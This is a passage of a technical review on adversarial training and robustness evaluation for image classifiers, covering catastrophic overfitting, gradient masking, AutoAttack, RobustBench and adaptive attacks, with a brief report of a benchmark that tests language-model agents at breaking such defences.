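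Ensemble adversarial training adds examples to the training data that were perturbed using other networks, trained beforehand and kept fixed. Because these perturbations do not depend on the network being trained, it cannot weaken them by distorting its own loss surface and has to learn to classify the perturbed examples. A network trained this way won the first round of a 2017 competition on defences, in which other entrants attacked it without access to its weights. The accompanying theorem also concerns such black-box attackers, and only those whose attacks are not much stronger on average than the ones used in training. It does not cover an attacker who runs PGD on the network itself.

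### Random starts

Tramèr and colleagues also found that FGSM became a stronger attack when they shifted the image by a small random amount before computing the gradient, because this moved it out of the sharply curved region around the original. In *Fast is better than free* (2020), Wong, Rice and Kolter trained with a larger random start. Their method draws a random perturbation from the whole perturbation set, takes one step of size α, clips the result to the budget and updates the weights.

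They trained CIFAR-10 networks with a budget of 8/255 and tested them with 50-step PGD from ten random starts.

| Starting perturbation | Step size | Clean accuracy (%) | PGD accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8/255 | 85.2 | 0.0 |
| Left over from the previous batch | 8/255 | 86.0 | 42.4 |
| Random | 8/255 | 85.3 | 44.0 |
| Random | 10/255 | 83.8 | 46.1 |
| Random | 16/255 | 86.1 | 0.0 |

Wong and colleagues described their single-step method as equal to PGD training in a fraction of the time. It reached 45% robust accuracy in six minutes, compared with a reported 80 hours for PGD. Much of that gap came from general techniques for fast training, such as low-precision arithmetic and a learning rate that rises and then falls. When they applied the same techniques to seven-step PGD, it reached 50.7% in 69 minutes. The single-step method took 12 minutes in that comparison, making it nearly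 six times faster, but its robust accuracy was between four and five points lower.

Wong and colleagues also noticed that the networks in the failed runs gained robustness for a while and then lost it within an epoch. They named this loss catastrophic overfitting. When stopped before this point, the run without a random start reached 38.9% robust accuracy, but its clean accuracy was 14 points lower.

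### How a collapse unfolds

*Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (Andriushchenko and Flammarion, 2020) tracks gradient alignment in a CIFAR-10 network during single-step adversarial training. Gradient alignment is the average cosine between the loss gradient at an image and the loss gradient at a random point in the perturbation set around it. It equals 1 if the loss is linear within that set.

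Early in training, a single FGSM step is almost as effective as PGD. Randomly initialised weights give a fairly smooth loss, with an alignment of about 0.85, and until the collapse the loss under PGD was never more than 1.05 times the loss under FGSM.

Then the gradients begin to change direction. A log with one entry per epoch is too coarse to show this stage, but Pan checked a similar run every 50 batches. Over 200 to 300 batches, the cosine between the training attack's direction and a PGD direction fell from 0.79 to 0.32. Robust accuracy fell only after that, and most of the drop took about 75 batches. The first images to become vulnerable tended to be those the network had classified by the smallest margins.

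In Andriushchenko and Flammarion's run, the collapse came around epoch 23. Accuracy under PGD dropped from 40.1% to 0.0%, accuracy under FGSM jumped from 43.5% to 86.7%, and gradient alignment fell from 0.95 to 0.05. From then on, the training attack has almost no effect, so the network is essentially training on clean images. Its clean accuracy improves, and the training loss does not push it back toward robustness.

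Andriushchenko and Flammarion reproduced the collapse even in a network with a single convolutional layer of four filters. One filter had become a type of edge detector known to amplify fine noise, and its weights had grown far larger than those of the other filters. Setting that filter to zero raised gradient alignment from 0.08 to 0.71. They could not find a filter with a comparable effect in deep networks.

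### Why a random start helps, and when it stops helping

Wong and colleagues thought that random starts help by making the perturbations more varied. Plain FGSM always moves every pixel value by exactly ε, to a corner of the perturbation set, whereas a random start also produces perturbations in the interior. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested this by forcing the perturbations in PGD training to the corners. Robust accuracy was 50.6%, against 50.5% for ordinary PGD training, so training only on corners did not reduce robustness.

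They proposed instead that the random start makes the perturbation shorter. Some pixel values start near one edge of their range, and the step then carries them only part of the way to the other edge. For a picture with d values, the expected ℓ2 length of the perturbation is at most

√d · √(ε²/3 + α²/2 − α³/(6ε))

A shorter perturbation stays closer to the region where the linear approximation holds. With the recommended step of α = 1.25ε, the formula gives a length of 0.89ε√d. At a budget of 8/255, that is the length of an FGSM perturbation of about 7/255. With α = 2ε, the formula gives ε√d, the full length of plain FGSM, because a step that long moves every value to an edge of the budget wherever it started. This explains why, in the last row of the table above, training with a random start and a 16/255 step collapsed just as it did without a random start.

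If length is what matters, plain FGSM with a shorter step should work as well as FGSM with a random start, and it did. With early stopping, FGSM reached 45.4% with a step of 7/255 and no randomness, 45.6% with a random start, and 36.4% with the full 8/255 step.

If this explanation is right, the benefit should also run out as the budget grows, because even a shortened perturbation eventually leaves the linear region. On CIFAR-10, a random start raised the largest workable budget from 6/255 to 9/255, but robust accuracy was zero at 10/255. At 16/255, early stopping preserved 22.24% robust accuracy, compared with 30.65% for ten-step PGD training. Two-step PGD training also collapsed at large budgets, so the failure is not unique to FGSM, although it happens sooner with fewer steps. On ImageNet, where budgets are usually smaller, Andriushchenko and Flammarion saw no collapse at 2/255 or 4/255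 even with plain FGSM.

### Competing explanations

Researchers agree that after a collapse, a single gradient step no longer finds harmful perturbations, but they disagree about what causes the collapse and why it persists.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion attribute the collapse mainly to the failure of the linear approximation. Their best evidence is that adding a penalty on low gradient alignment to FGSM training, a method they call GradAlign, prevented the collapse at every budget they tried, up to 32/255. But in *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that training with GradAlign collapsed in all three of their runs at 16/255. Different training settings may explain the discrepancy, but GradAlign is less dependable than it first seemed.

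Mehouachi and Jabari (2025), in *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio*, add a reason why the approximation fails under ℓ∞ budgets in particular. In their experiments training with ℓ2 perturbations did not collapse. An ℓ2 step follows the gradient g itself, while an ℓ∞ step follows only its signs, and the cosine between the two is

‖g‖₁ / (√d · ‖g‖₂)

The cosine between the gradient and the ℓ∞ step is 1 if the gradient is spread evenly over all the pixel values, and 0.1 if it sits entirely in 1% of them, in equal amounts. In the second case, almost all of the step goes into pixel values that have hardly any effect on the loss to first order, and the picture moves a long way in a direction about which the gradient gives little information. Mehouachi and Jabari found that concentrated gradients accompany the collapse, and they prevent it by moving the training norm towards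 ℓ2 when the gradient is concentrated.

During training, some FGSM perturbations lower the loss instead of raising it, much as *Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding* had described. In the doctoral thesis *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks*, Runqi Lin calls the resulting inputs abnormal adversarial examples. Training on them distorts the decision boundary further, which produces more of them. Lin found that suppressing them prevents the collapse.

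In *SORA*, Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026) connect the abnormal examples to the fixed length of the step. They tested a collapsed network, trained at 8/255, with FGSM steps of other sizes. Accuracy was high at 6/255 but dropped sharply at 2/255. The network had learned to classify correctly where the training step lands, but not at shorter distances along it. In 2016, Kurakin and colleagues had similarly found that networks trained with one fixed budget resisted only that budget, so they drew the budget at random for each picture. But abnormal examples probably do not start the collapse, because in the run that Teymourian and colleagues tracked, the gradients began to turn before the share of abnormal examples rose. The feedback would then explain the speed of the collapse better than its onset.

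Zhao and colleagues compare the collapse to a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that an attacker plants by adding a fixed pattern, the trigger, to training pictures so that the network associates it with a label. They argue that FGSM perturbations contain a weak trigger for each class, and that a collapsed network detects it through a pathway separate from the one it uses for clean pictures. The idea behind label leaking was similar. To test their explanation, they averaged the perturbations for each class and penalised any new perturbation that resembled its class average. At 16/255 on CIFAR-10, final accuracy under ten-step PGD rose from 0% to 34%. They also found that a few weights in collapsed networks lie far from their layer's average, and that penalising these outliers also prevented the collapse.

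Both interventions worked, but each constrains training in ways that might help for other reasons. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that in one of the two methods they studied, the class patterns made up only a small part of the perturbations. Pan's results are also some evidence against a compact, separate pathway. Restoring the pre-collapse values of the 20% of weight blocks that had changed most raised robust accuracy only from 4% to 13%, compared with 41% before the collapse. The damage seems to be spread across features that the network also uses for other things.

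Pan attributes the collapse to the weights, which training fails to correct. He trained a standard network on CIFAR-10 with plain FGSM at 8/255 and saved both the current weights and their running average every 100 batches. Between two successive checkpoints, the accuracy of the current weights under ten-step PGD fell from 44% to 11%, while that of the averaged weights stayed between 44% and 46%.

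He then moved in a straight line from the averaged weights to the current ones, recomputing the training attack at each point:

w(s) = w_avg + s · (w − w_avg), with s from 0 to 1

Pan did this for 12 pairs of checkpoints. The training loss changed by no more than 7.5% along every path, but robustness fell by 69% to 77% on the paths that ended in a collapsed network. The collapsed networks did not have a lower training loss. Because the loss is almost flat along these paths, gradient descent barely pushes the weights back, and Pan concludes that they drift toward collapse through random noise in training.

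The flatness of the loss is well measured and explains why a collapsed run does not recover. The claim about noise is weaker. Pan concedes that in plain FGSM training the drift has a consistent direction and eventually shifts the average too, which random noise would not do. The drift must have another cause, and feedback from abnormal examples is a plausible one. The explanations are more compatible than their presentation as rivals suggests. In a combined account, curvature makes the single step unreliable, training on its bad examples adds to the curvature, and a flat loss leaves nothing to reverse the change.

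### Remedies, by robustness and cost

Pan and Yao compared over twenty methods with the same network, schedule and perturbation budget of 8/255. Pan later tested his own remedy under the same conditions. The table shows robust accuracy under AutoAttack, and the times are for CIFAR-10. Every method listed uses weight averaging.

| Method | What it adds to FGSM training | CIFAR-10 (%) | CIFAR-100 (%) | Minutes |
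|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain FGSM | nothing | 37.3 | 16.6 | 33 |
| FGSM-RS | random start | 43.1 | 21.4 | 32 |
| N-FGSM | larger random start | 47.8 | 24.9 | 32 |
| GradAlign | penalty on misaligned gradients | 48.0 | 25.4 | 94 |
| FGSM-RS-CS | random start and smoother convergence | 48.6 | 26.2 | 30 |
| FGSM-PGI | start based on earlier perturbations | 49.9 | 26.3 | 44 |
| LIET | removal of label information | 50.0 | 26.6 | 43 |
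| NuAT | penalty on differences between clean and perturbed outputs | 50.1 | 14.4 | 49 |
| Pan's guard | two such penalties and a reset to the averaged weights | 50.5 | 27.2 | 63 |
| PGD training | ten steps instead of one | 50.5 | 26.9 | 117 |

At this budget, the best single-step methods match PGD training in about half the time or less. FGSM-RS-CS is the obvious choice when computing time is the main limit, since it loses about two points on CIFAR-10 but takes a quarter of the time. GradAlign is hard to justify on these figures. Memory matters too, because FGSM-PGI needs 18.6 gigabytes on Tiny-ImageNet, four times as much as LIET.

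The benchmark scores each method at the checkpoint that did best on held-out images, so the scores can hide a collapse. Plain FGSM gets 37.3% only because the benchmark keeps a checkpoint from before the collapse or one that averaging has protected. The spread between runs is a better guide to reliability. FGSM-RS varied by 5.3 points on CIFAR-10. ELLE averaged 32.5% with a standard deviation of 25.3, which means some runs collapsed and others did not. Pan co-authored the benchmark, LIET and the guard.

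The guard resets the current weights to their running average whenever accuracy under ten-step PGD on held-out images drops more than 8 points below its best so far. Pan's underlying method collapsed in two of four CIFAR-10 runs without the guard and in none of four with it, although four runs are too few to rule out a true failure rate as high as 53% with the guard. The guard works only if the running average is still good, and adding it to plain FGSM gave only 38.3% accuracy.

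A good result on CIFAR may not carry over to other pictures. Teymourian and colleagues trained on PathMNIST, a set of medical images of tissue, where N-FGSM scored 1.9% under AutoAttack. Lin's penalty on abnormal examples scored the same. Their own method, SORA, reached 35.5% with the settings it used everywhere else. SORA adjusts the maximum step size as training goes on:

α* = 0.02 / (1 − v), but never more than 2ε

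The number v is a running measure of how closely the gradient at the perturbed picture agrees with the gradient that produced the perturbation. When they agree closely, v is near 1 and the step can be long. With a budget of 8/255, the limit on the step size is capped at 16/255 once v exceeds about 0.68, and falls to about 10/255 at v = 0.5 and 5/255 at v = 0. For each pixel value, the method then draws a separate step size between zero and this limit. SORA used the longest step almost throughout on CIFAR-10 but kept shortening the step on PathMNIST. This probably explains why remedies tuned on CIFAR-10 failed on PathMNIST, since the loss on CIFAR-10 rarely becomes curved enough to test them.

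### Noticing a collapse in practice

A collapse does not show up in the training loss, and the only sign of it in accuracy under FGSM, the training attack, is that the accuracy is suspiciously high. A sharp rise in FGSM accuracy within an epoch, or FGSM accuracy higher than clean accuracy, is a strong warning. A moderate gap between FGSM and PGD accuracy is not a strong warning, since Pan found gaps of 15 points in runs that had not collapsed.

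The most practical way to check for collapse is to measure accuracy under ten-step PGD on about 1,000 held-out images after every epoch. In 600 epochs of healthy training with Pan's method, this accuracy never fell more than 6.5 points below its previous best, and in every collapse he observed with this check, it dropped by at least 9.6 points in the first bad epoch. These limits may differ for other methods and datasets. In one run, a threshold of 8 points triggered a reset in time, and the network finished with 50.6% accuracy under AutoAttack. A threshold of 10 points triggered the reset one epoch later, and the network finished at 7.9%. Checking with a three-step attack is worse than not checking, because accuracy under that attack rises during the collapse.

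Teymourian and colleagues get an earlier warning, with little extra computation, by tracking the cosine between two input gradients. Single-step training already computes the first gradient to produce the perturbation. The second, at the perturbed image, can be computed during the weight update by continuing backpropagation one layer further, to the input. In their run, the cosine began to drop around batch 3,775, about 50 batches before FGSM and PGD accuracy visibly separated.

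Both checks can miss a collapse. In one of Pan's collapsed runs, accuracy under ten-step PGD on the held-out images stayed at 59% and the gradients looked healthy to the end, but accuracy under 50-step PGD on the test set was 25.6%. The only visible anomaly was a clean accuracy of 92.6%, compared with about 80% in healthy runs of the same method.

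## Checking that measured robustness is real

An attack can fail because the perturbation set contains no change that causes an error, or because the attack missed one that exists. Large overestimates of robustness usually come from gradient masking, where misleading gradients hide a model's errors from attacks. A network can learn to mask its gradients, as happens when single-step adversarial training collapses. A defence can also mask them by design. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner call this "obfuscated gradients" in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), and describe three forms and a way to get around each.

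### Shattered, stochastic and vanishing gradients

Shattered gradients are missing or wrong, usually because the defence contains a step that has no useful derivative. Thermometer encoding, for example, replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, 0.68 becomes six ones and four zeros. A tiny change to the value doesn't change the row, so the gradient is zero and PGD has no direction to follow. But adding 8/255 raises the value to 0.711, which turns the seventh digit into a one and may change the network's output substantially.

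Athalye and colleagues get around this with backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). The attack runs the defended network unchanged to get its output, but when computing the gradient, it replaces the step that has no usable gradient with a similar, smooth function. If the step is a filter that returns nearly the same picture, the attack can skip it when computing the gradient.

Defences that add randomness when they classify produce stochastic gradients. Suppose the gradient for one pixel value is normally distributed over the defence's random choices, with a mean of 0.1 and a standard deviation of 1. A single draw then has the right sign only 54% of the time, while the average of 400 draws has it 98% of the time. Expectation over transformation (EOT) averages draws in this way at every step of the attack.

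Vanishing and exploding gradients arise when the defence runs a long chain of computations, such as a loop that cleans up the picture before the model classifies it. If each of 50 rounds halves the gradient, about 10⁻¹⁵ of it remains at the end. If each round multiplies it by 1.5, it grows by a factor of more than 600 million. The attack can avoid this by searching only among pictures that the loop leaves unchanged, because it can then compute its gradient without going through the loop. BPDA can also work.

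### Nine defences from one conference

Athalye and colleagues tested these methods on nine defences from the 2018 International Conference on Learning Representations. All nine papers claimed robustness to white-box attackers without proving it. Seven of the defences relied on obfuscated gradients, and the new attacks defeated six of those completely and one partially.

| Defence | Masking | Dataset | Accuracy under attack (%) |
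|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | shattered | CIFAR-10 | 0 |
| Input transformations, such as compression | shattered | ImageNet | 0 |
| Detection by local intrinsic dimensionality | shattered | CIFAR-10 | 5 |
| Stochastic activation pruning | stochastic | CIFAR-10 | 0 |
| Random resizing and padding | stochastic | ImageNet | 0 |
| PixelDefend, which cleans pictures with a generative model | vanishing | CIFAR-10 | 9 |
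| Defense-GAN, a similar method | vanishing | MNIST | 55 |
| PGD adversarial training | none found | CIFAR-10 | 47 |
| Cascade adversarial training | none found | CIFAR-10 | 15 |

The budgets differ, so the rows are not a ranking. Cascade training, for instance, was tested at about half the budget used for PGD training. The designers of random resizing had dismissed an attack over many random choices as computationally impossible. That attack, run with EOT, cut accuracy from 32.8% to zero.

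PGD training survived because it adds nothing that blocks or randomises gradients. It also tends to flatten the loss, which makes gradients more useful to the attacker. Gradient attacks on the trained network succeed on many pictures, and Mądry and colleagues had already run the tests that usually reveal gradient masking.

Combining PGD training with another defence can reduce robustness. Thermometer encoding with adversarial training had a reported accuracy of 80%, but BPDA reduced this to 30%, well below the accuracy of PGD training alone. The attack used in training was too weak to find the perturbations that BPDA finds, so the network never learned to resist them.

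### The warning signs

Masking often produces results that would be impossible if the attacks were working properly. Athalye and colleagues list the first four of these signs. The fifth is a more general sign that an attack has not finished its search.

1. A single-step attack beats a multi-step one. PGD can reach any perturbation that FGSM can, so if it does worse, it is probably stuck at a local maximum of the loss.
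2. A black-box attack beats a white-box one, although a white-box attacker could run the same attack.
3. An unlimited budget does not reduce accuracy to zero. With no limit, the attacker could replace the whole picture with one from another class.
4. Random search finds errors that gradient attacks miss. Random changes are rarely harmful, so if 100,000 of them include one that fools the model, a working gradient attack should have found one as well.
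5. More steps keep lowering accuracy. The attack has not converged, and the last figure is just where the tester stopped.

The fifth sign that Athalye and colleagues list is that a larger perturbation budget does not raise the attack's success rate. A larger budget should raise it, because the larger perturbation set contains the smaller one.

The third sign already applies at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.5, because an attacker can then turn every picture the same uniform grey, and no model can do better than chance. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) describes a published defence with nearly 40% accuracy at that budget on CIFAR-10. The defence's designers had cited the accuracy curve that includes this result as evidence against masking, because accuracy fell steeply as the budget grew.

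Another defence they examined shows the fifth sign. It trains several networks to disagree with one another, and its designers reported 48.4% accuracy at a budget of 0.01. Their attack took ten steps, each a tenth of the budget, which is too few to cross the perturbation set from one side to the other. Tripling the step size cut accuracy to 26%, using 50 steps cut it to 20%, and using 250 steps cut it to 10%. More steps made no difference, but three attempts per picture cut accuracy to 7%, and repeated runs of a different attack, which starts from a misclassified picture and moves along the decision boundary, cut it to zero.

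A defence can mask gradients without showing any of these signs, although some researchers have treated their absence as proof that it does not. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) gives a counterexample. Parametric noise injection adds random noise inside an adversarially trained network, and its designers had reported none of the five original signs. On 100 ImageNet classes at a budget of 4/255, the noise raised accuracy under ten-step PGD from 50.9% to 60.6%. When the attack averaged its gradients over 25 draws, accuracy was 44.5%, below the 50.9% without noise, so the noise had made the network less robust.

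### A worked example

The accuracies below are invented. They describe two CIFAR-10 models tested on 1,000 pictures, with a budget of 8/255 unless the row gives another.

| Test | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Clean pictures | 88% | 85% |
| FGSM | 55% | 57% |
| PGD, 10 steps | 62% | 52% |
| PGD, 100 steps | 57% | 51% |
| PGD, 1,000 steps | 49% | 51% |
| PGD, 100 steps, budget 128/255 | 21% | 0% |
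| Examples made on another network | 66% | 70% |
| Black-box random search that uses the model's scores | 41% | 56% |
| Pictures fooled by random noise but by no gradient attack | 40 | 0 |
| All attacks at 8/255, worst result for each picture | 33% | 50% |

Model A shows every sign on the list, although a paper that reported only ten-step PGD would rank it ten points above model B. FGSM lowers A's accuracy by seven points more than ten-step PGD does, and the black-box search lowers it by eight points more than the longest PGD attack. Accuracy is 21% at a budget of 128/255, but it should be no higher than 10%, because that budget is enough to turn every picture grey. Random noise makes the model misclassify 40 pictures on which the gradient attacks failed. Accuracy is also still falling between 100 and 1,000 steps.

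The examples made on another network are weaker than PGD on both models, so they provide no information about A. Because such attacks often transfer poorly, withstanding them is weak evidence that a defence is robust.

The table shows only that model A's robust accuracy is at most 33%. This figure counts a picture as an error if any attack fools it, which is stricter than taking the lowest accuracy in the column. The next step would be to find the cause, for example by averaging gradients, changing the attack's loss or replacing a suspect component. Model B shows none of the signs, so 50% is a more credible estimate for it, though still an upper bound.

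### AutoAttack

Many overestimates of robustness come from badly chosen attack settings, so a test with no settings to choose removes one source of error. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduced such a test, AutoAttack. It runs four attacks in turn, each on the pictures that the earlier attacks failed to make the model misclassify.

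The first is Auto-PGD (APGD) with cross-entropy, the usual classification loss. It avoids a badly chosen step size by adjusting the size as it runs. The step size starts at twice the perturbation budget, and the attack checks its progress at set points, the first after 22 of its 100 steps. If fewer than three quarters of the recent steps raised the loss, or if the best loss has stalled, it halves the step size and restarts from the best point so far. This lets the attack explore the perturbation set with large steps before refining the result with smaller ones.

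The second attack is APGD with a different loss, which deals with gradients that vanish because the logits are large. Suppose the logits are 5, 3 and 1, and the first belongs to the right label. The cross-entropy gradient shrinks with the probability left for the wrong labels, here about 0.13. Multiplying every logit by 10 leaves the label the same but cuts that probability to 2 × 10⁻⁹. Multiplying them by 100 cuts it to about 10⁻⁸⁷, which standard 32-bit arithmetic rounds to zero. Croce and Hein replace cross-entropy with the difference of logits ratio:

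DLR = −(z_y − largest other logit) / (largest logit − third-largest logit)

Here z_y is the logit of the correct label. In the example, the loss is −(5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = −0.5, and scaling the logits does not change it. AutoAttack uses a variant that targets each of the nine highest-scoring wrong labels in turn.

The third attack, FAB, looks for the smallest change that alters the label. Because it searches for the decision boundary instead of the highest loss, it can succeed on pictures where APGD fails. The fourth, Square Attack, makes random changes and keeps those that help, using up to 5,000 queries. It uses no gradients, so it can expose masking that defeats the other three.

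The next table shows how the attacks complement each other on CIFAR-10. It compares PGD training with defences from Pang and co-workers, from Wang and Zhang, and from Xiao and co-workers. All figures are accuracies in percent.

| Model | Clean | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, DLR | FAB | Square | AutoAttack | Originally reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training | 87.1 | 44.8 | 44.3 | 44.8 | 53.1 | 44.0 | 47.0 |
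| Pang | 93.5 | 89.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 35.8 | 0.0 | 31.4 |
| Wang and Zhang | 92.8 | 69.6 | 29.7 | 29.1 | 66.8 | 26.9 | 66.9 |
| Xiao | 79.3 | 40.0 | 32.3 | 79.3 | 20.4 | 18.5 | 52.4 |

The cross-entropy attack nearly fails on Pang's model, and FAB finds no adversarial examples on Xiao's. Different attacks fool Wang and Zhang's model on different pictures, so combining them gives a lower accuracy than any single attack does. AutoAttack gave a lower accuracy than the original paper for 48 of 49 models without random components, and the gap was more than 10 points for 13 of them. For the remaining model, the two results differed by 0.03 points, and the original test had used PGD with 180 restarts.

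Croce and Hein present AutoAttack as a minimum test, and it can overestimate robustness. The measured robustness of Xiao's model fell from 18.5% to 7.4% when Square Attack ran with 30 restarts instead of one. Defences with random components need a version of AutoAttack that averages over the randomness, and even that may not be enough. In *AUTO-ART*, Talluri (2026) reviews the field and points to imbalanced gradients, where one part of the loss dominates and pulls the attack in a poor direction. An attack designed for this problem beat AutoAttack on 16 of 20 defended models. Talluri also cites diffusion purification, which uses an image-generating model to remove perturbations. Its apparent robustness collapsed once attackers computed the gradients correctly and sampled enough of the randomness.

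### RobustBench's rules

A fixed test also lets researchers compare defences. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) set up *RobustBench*, a public leaderboard for which they run AutoAttack themselves. For ℓ∞ attacks, perturbations are limited to 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and 4/255 on ImageNet. *VanillaBench* (2026) still calls RobustBench the most widely used standard benchmark for robustness.

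RobustBench accepts only models that generally have non-zero gradients with respect to their input, give their output without randomness, and run no optimisation loop while classifying. The three kinds of model this excludes roughly match the three forms of obfuscated gradients. Croce and colleagues acknowledge that these rules could bias the leaderboard, since randomness can sometimes bring real robustness. They keep the rules because no standard attack works reliably on the excluded models.

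Each entry also needs a public paper and a copy of the trained model. Entries without the model can appear temporarily, marked as unverified, if their designers have run AutoAttack. If any other attack achieves a lower accuracy, the leaderboard lists that figure too, which discourages designers from tuning a defence to AutoAttack alone. AutoAttack also issues a warning when Square Attack lowers accuracy by more than 0.2 points after the gradient attacks have finished. This check, prompted by Xiao's model, automatically detects the second warning sign.

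Attack-based tests like these give an upper bound on robust accuracy. Certified methods give a lower bound by proving, for individual inputs, that no allowed perturbation changes the predicted label. Certified bounds are often far below the true robust accuracy, especially for models not trained for certification, but they can be close. Croce and Hein cite an MNIST network with a certified accuracy of 93.32%, against 93.96% under AutoAttack.

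### When TRADES overstates its robustness

RobustBench's exclusions do not rule out masking that an ordinary network learns. Training against several norms at once has produced it on MNIST, and *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES* reports it in one of the most common training methods. Two networks trained on CIFAR-100 with identical settings, except for the random seed, gave these accuracies:

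| Run | Clean | PGD, 10 steps | Square | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regular | 53.6% | 24.4% | 24.3% | 20.3% |
| Unstable | 55.9% | 28.7% | 12.2% | 10.4% |

The unstable, masked network is more accurate on clean pictures and under PGD, but it is only about half as robust as the other. Choosing a checkpoint by its accuracy under ten-step PGD would therefore favour the less robust network.

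How often this happens depends on the settings. The next table shows how many runs out of ten were unstable, meaning that accuracy was at least 8 points higher under PGD than under Square Attack. The weight TRADES puts on robustness is β.

| β | Batch of 128 | Batch of 256 | Batch of 512 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 3 | 10 | 7 | 0 |
| 6 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Lowering the learning rate from 0.1 to 0.01 removed the problem at β = 3 with a batch size of 128, but not at β = 1. The problem was much rarer on CIFAR-10, with one unstable run in six at β = 1 and none at higher weights. The usual weight of 6 is therefore fairly safe, and the problem mainly affects people who lower it to gain clean accuracy.

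The likely cause is the TRADES attack, which searches for perturbations that make the outputs for clean and perturbed pictures differ, while training makes those outputs more similar. Training can meet its objective by making the network's loss surface so rugged that the attack no longer finds a large difference. In some epochs of an unstable run, accuracy was higher on perturbed training pictures than on clean ones, much as it was with label leaking.

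A measure called the first-order stationary condition (FOSC) can reveal the change during training. For a perturbation δ at the end of an ℓ∞ attack, with g the gradient of the loss at that point, it is

FOSC = ε‖g‖₁ − (δ₁g₁ + δ₂g₂ + … + δₙgₙ)

The first term is the most any allowed perturbation could contribute if the loss were linear, and the second is what δ contributes. An FOSC near zero means the attack has converged, while a large one means the gradient still points to a different perturbation. In the unstable runs, FOSC rose sharply while accuracy under PGD barely changed.

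The proposed remedy is to add random noise to the first ten batches of the next epoch whenever FOSC crosses a threshold. The noise disrupts training enough to move the network out of the rugged region. With the same seeds as the unstable runs, average accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 12.9% to 20.0%, which is about the same as in regular runs.

### Adaptive attacks

An adaptive attack is designed with full knowledge of how the defence works. By 2020 nearly all new defences had been tested against one, but Tramèr and colleagues used existing techniques to defeat all thirteen defences they took from leading conferences, including those designed to detect adversarial inputs. The original tests had mostly reused attacks designed for other defences, or used attacks too complicated to optimise well.

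Xiao's defence, one of the thirteen, keeps only the largest activations in each layer and sets the rest to zero, so a tiny change to the picture can switch many units on or off and make the loss jump. The gradient is correct at each point but doesn't show how the loss changes past the next jump. Tramèr and colleagues therefore averaged the gradient over 20,000 random points around the picture. In 100 steps, their attack cut an adversarially trained network's accuracy from a claimed 50% to 0.16%, far below what AutoAttack had found for the same type of defence.

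An attack can overstate a model's robustness if it maximizes the wrong loss. One classifier has a separate adversarially trained network for each label and picks the label whose network gives the highest score. Its designers attacked it by raising the highest score among the wrong labels, but an attack can do that by raising every score equally, which leaves the prediction unchanged. Tramèr and colleagues instead targeted one wrong label at a time and raised its score relative to the others. Accuracy under attack fell from 55% to 37%, with the model allowed to reject 5% of clean pictures.

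The attack's implementation can also be wrong. In one paper's tests, PGD succeeded 8.5% of the time with cross-entropy loss and over 32% with a loss based on logits, though the two usually give results within a few percentage points of each other. The attack code didn't take the sign of the gradient, so it barely changed the input wherever the cross-entropy gradient was tiny.

Several of the thirteen defences included adversarial training and ended up less robust than adversarial training alone. One was ME-Net, which deletes random pixels and reconstructs the picture. An attack that averaged over ME-Net's randomness cut the adversarially trained version's accuracy from 50% to 32%, while the same network with ordinary adversarial training keeps over 40%. As with thermometer encoding, the attack used in training was probably too weak against the added component.

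There is no rule for when to stop looking for a better attack, so researchers have to judge from the evidence. For the classifier with one network per label, Tramèr and colleagues stopped at 37% partly because doubling the steps to 200 and using ten restarts gained only one more percentage point. They also trusted the figure because the defence was simple and had no component likely to mask gradients. These reasons don't prove that no better attack exists.

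### Can AI agents do the testing?

Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks cannot be automated, because no single strategy worked on all thirteen defences. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models could carry out these attacks. An agent receives a defence's code and 1,000 pictures, and must return altered pictures within the budget. The benchmark has 51 implementations of defences from research papers and 24 simplified ones from a self-study course. A defence counts as broken if its accuracy on the altered pictures is less than half its accuracy on the originals.

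In March 2025, an agent running Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 75% of the course exercises but only 13% of the real defences. The newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet broke fewer of the exercises (54%) but more of the real defences (21%, or 11 of 51).

Much of the difficulty was in the code. The agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet got 31 of the 51 real defences to run in the required form and made 22 of them differentiable. It then built working FGSM attacks on 13 and working PGD attacks on 11. No model broke any of the 16 defences written in an early version of the TensorFlow software library, because the models kept calling functions that did not exist in that version. Other failures came from masking. When an agent had a gradient that did not lead to errors, it never found the right fix, and finding that fix is the step that most needs an adaptive attack.

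These figures are for models from early 2025. Agents have become much better at software work since then, so the figures do not show what current agents can do. The best possible score may also be below 100%. A PGD-trained model keeps 44.0% accuracy under AutoAttack, just above half of its clean accuracy of 87.1%, so even AutoAttack would not break this defense by the benchmark's definition.

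## How much robustness training buys and what it costs

The best adversarially trained networks now keep about 74% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, up from 44% for Mądry and colleagues' network. They also classify clean images more accurately than that network.

### Current records

As of April 2026, the highest CIFAR-10 accuracy on RobustBench that had held up against every reported attack was 73.71%. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) trained the network that achieved it on 300 million synthetic images, in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*. The leaderboard is somewhat out of date, since *VanillaBench* noted in July 2026 that the newest model on RobustBench dated from 2024.

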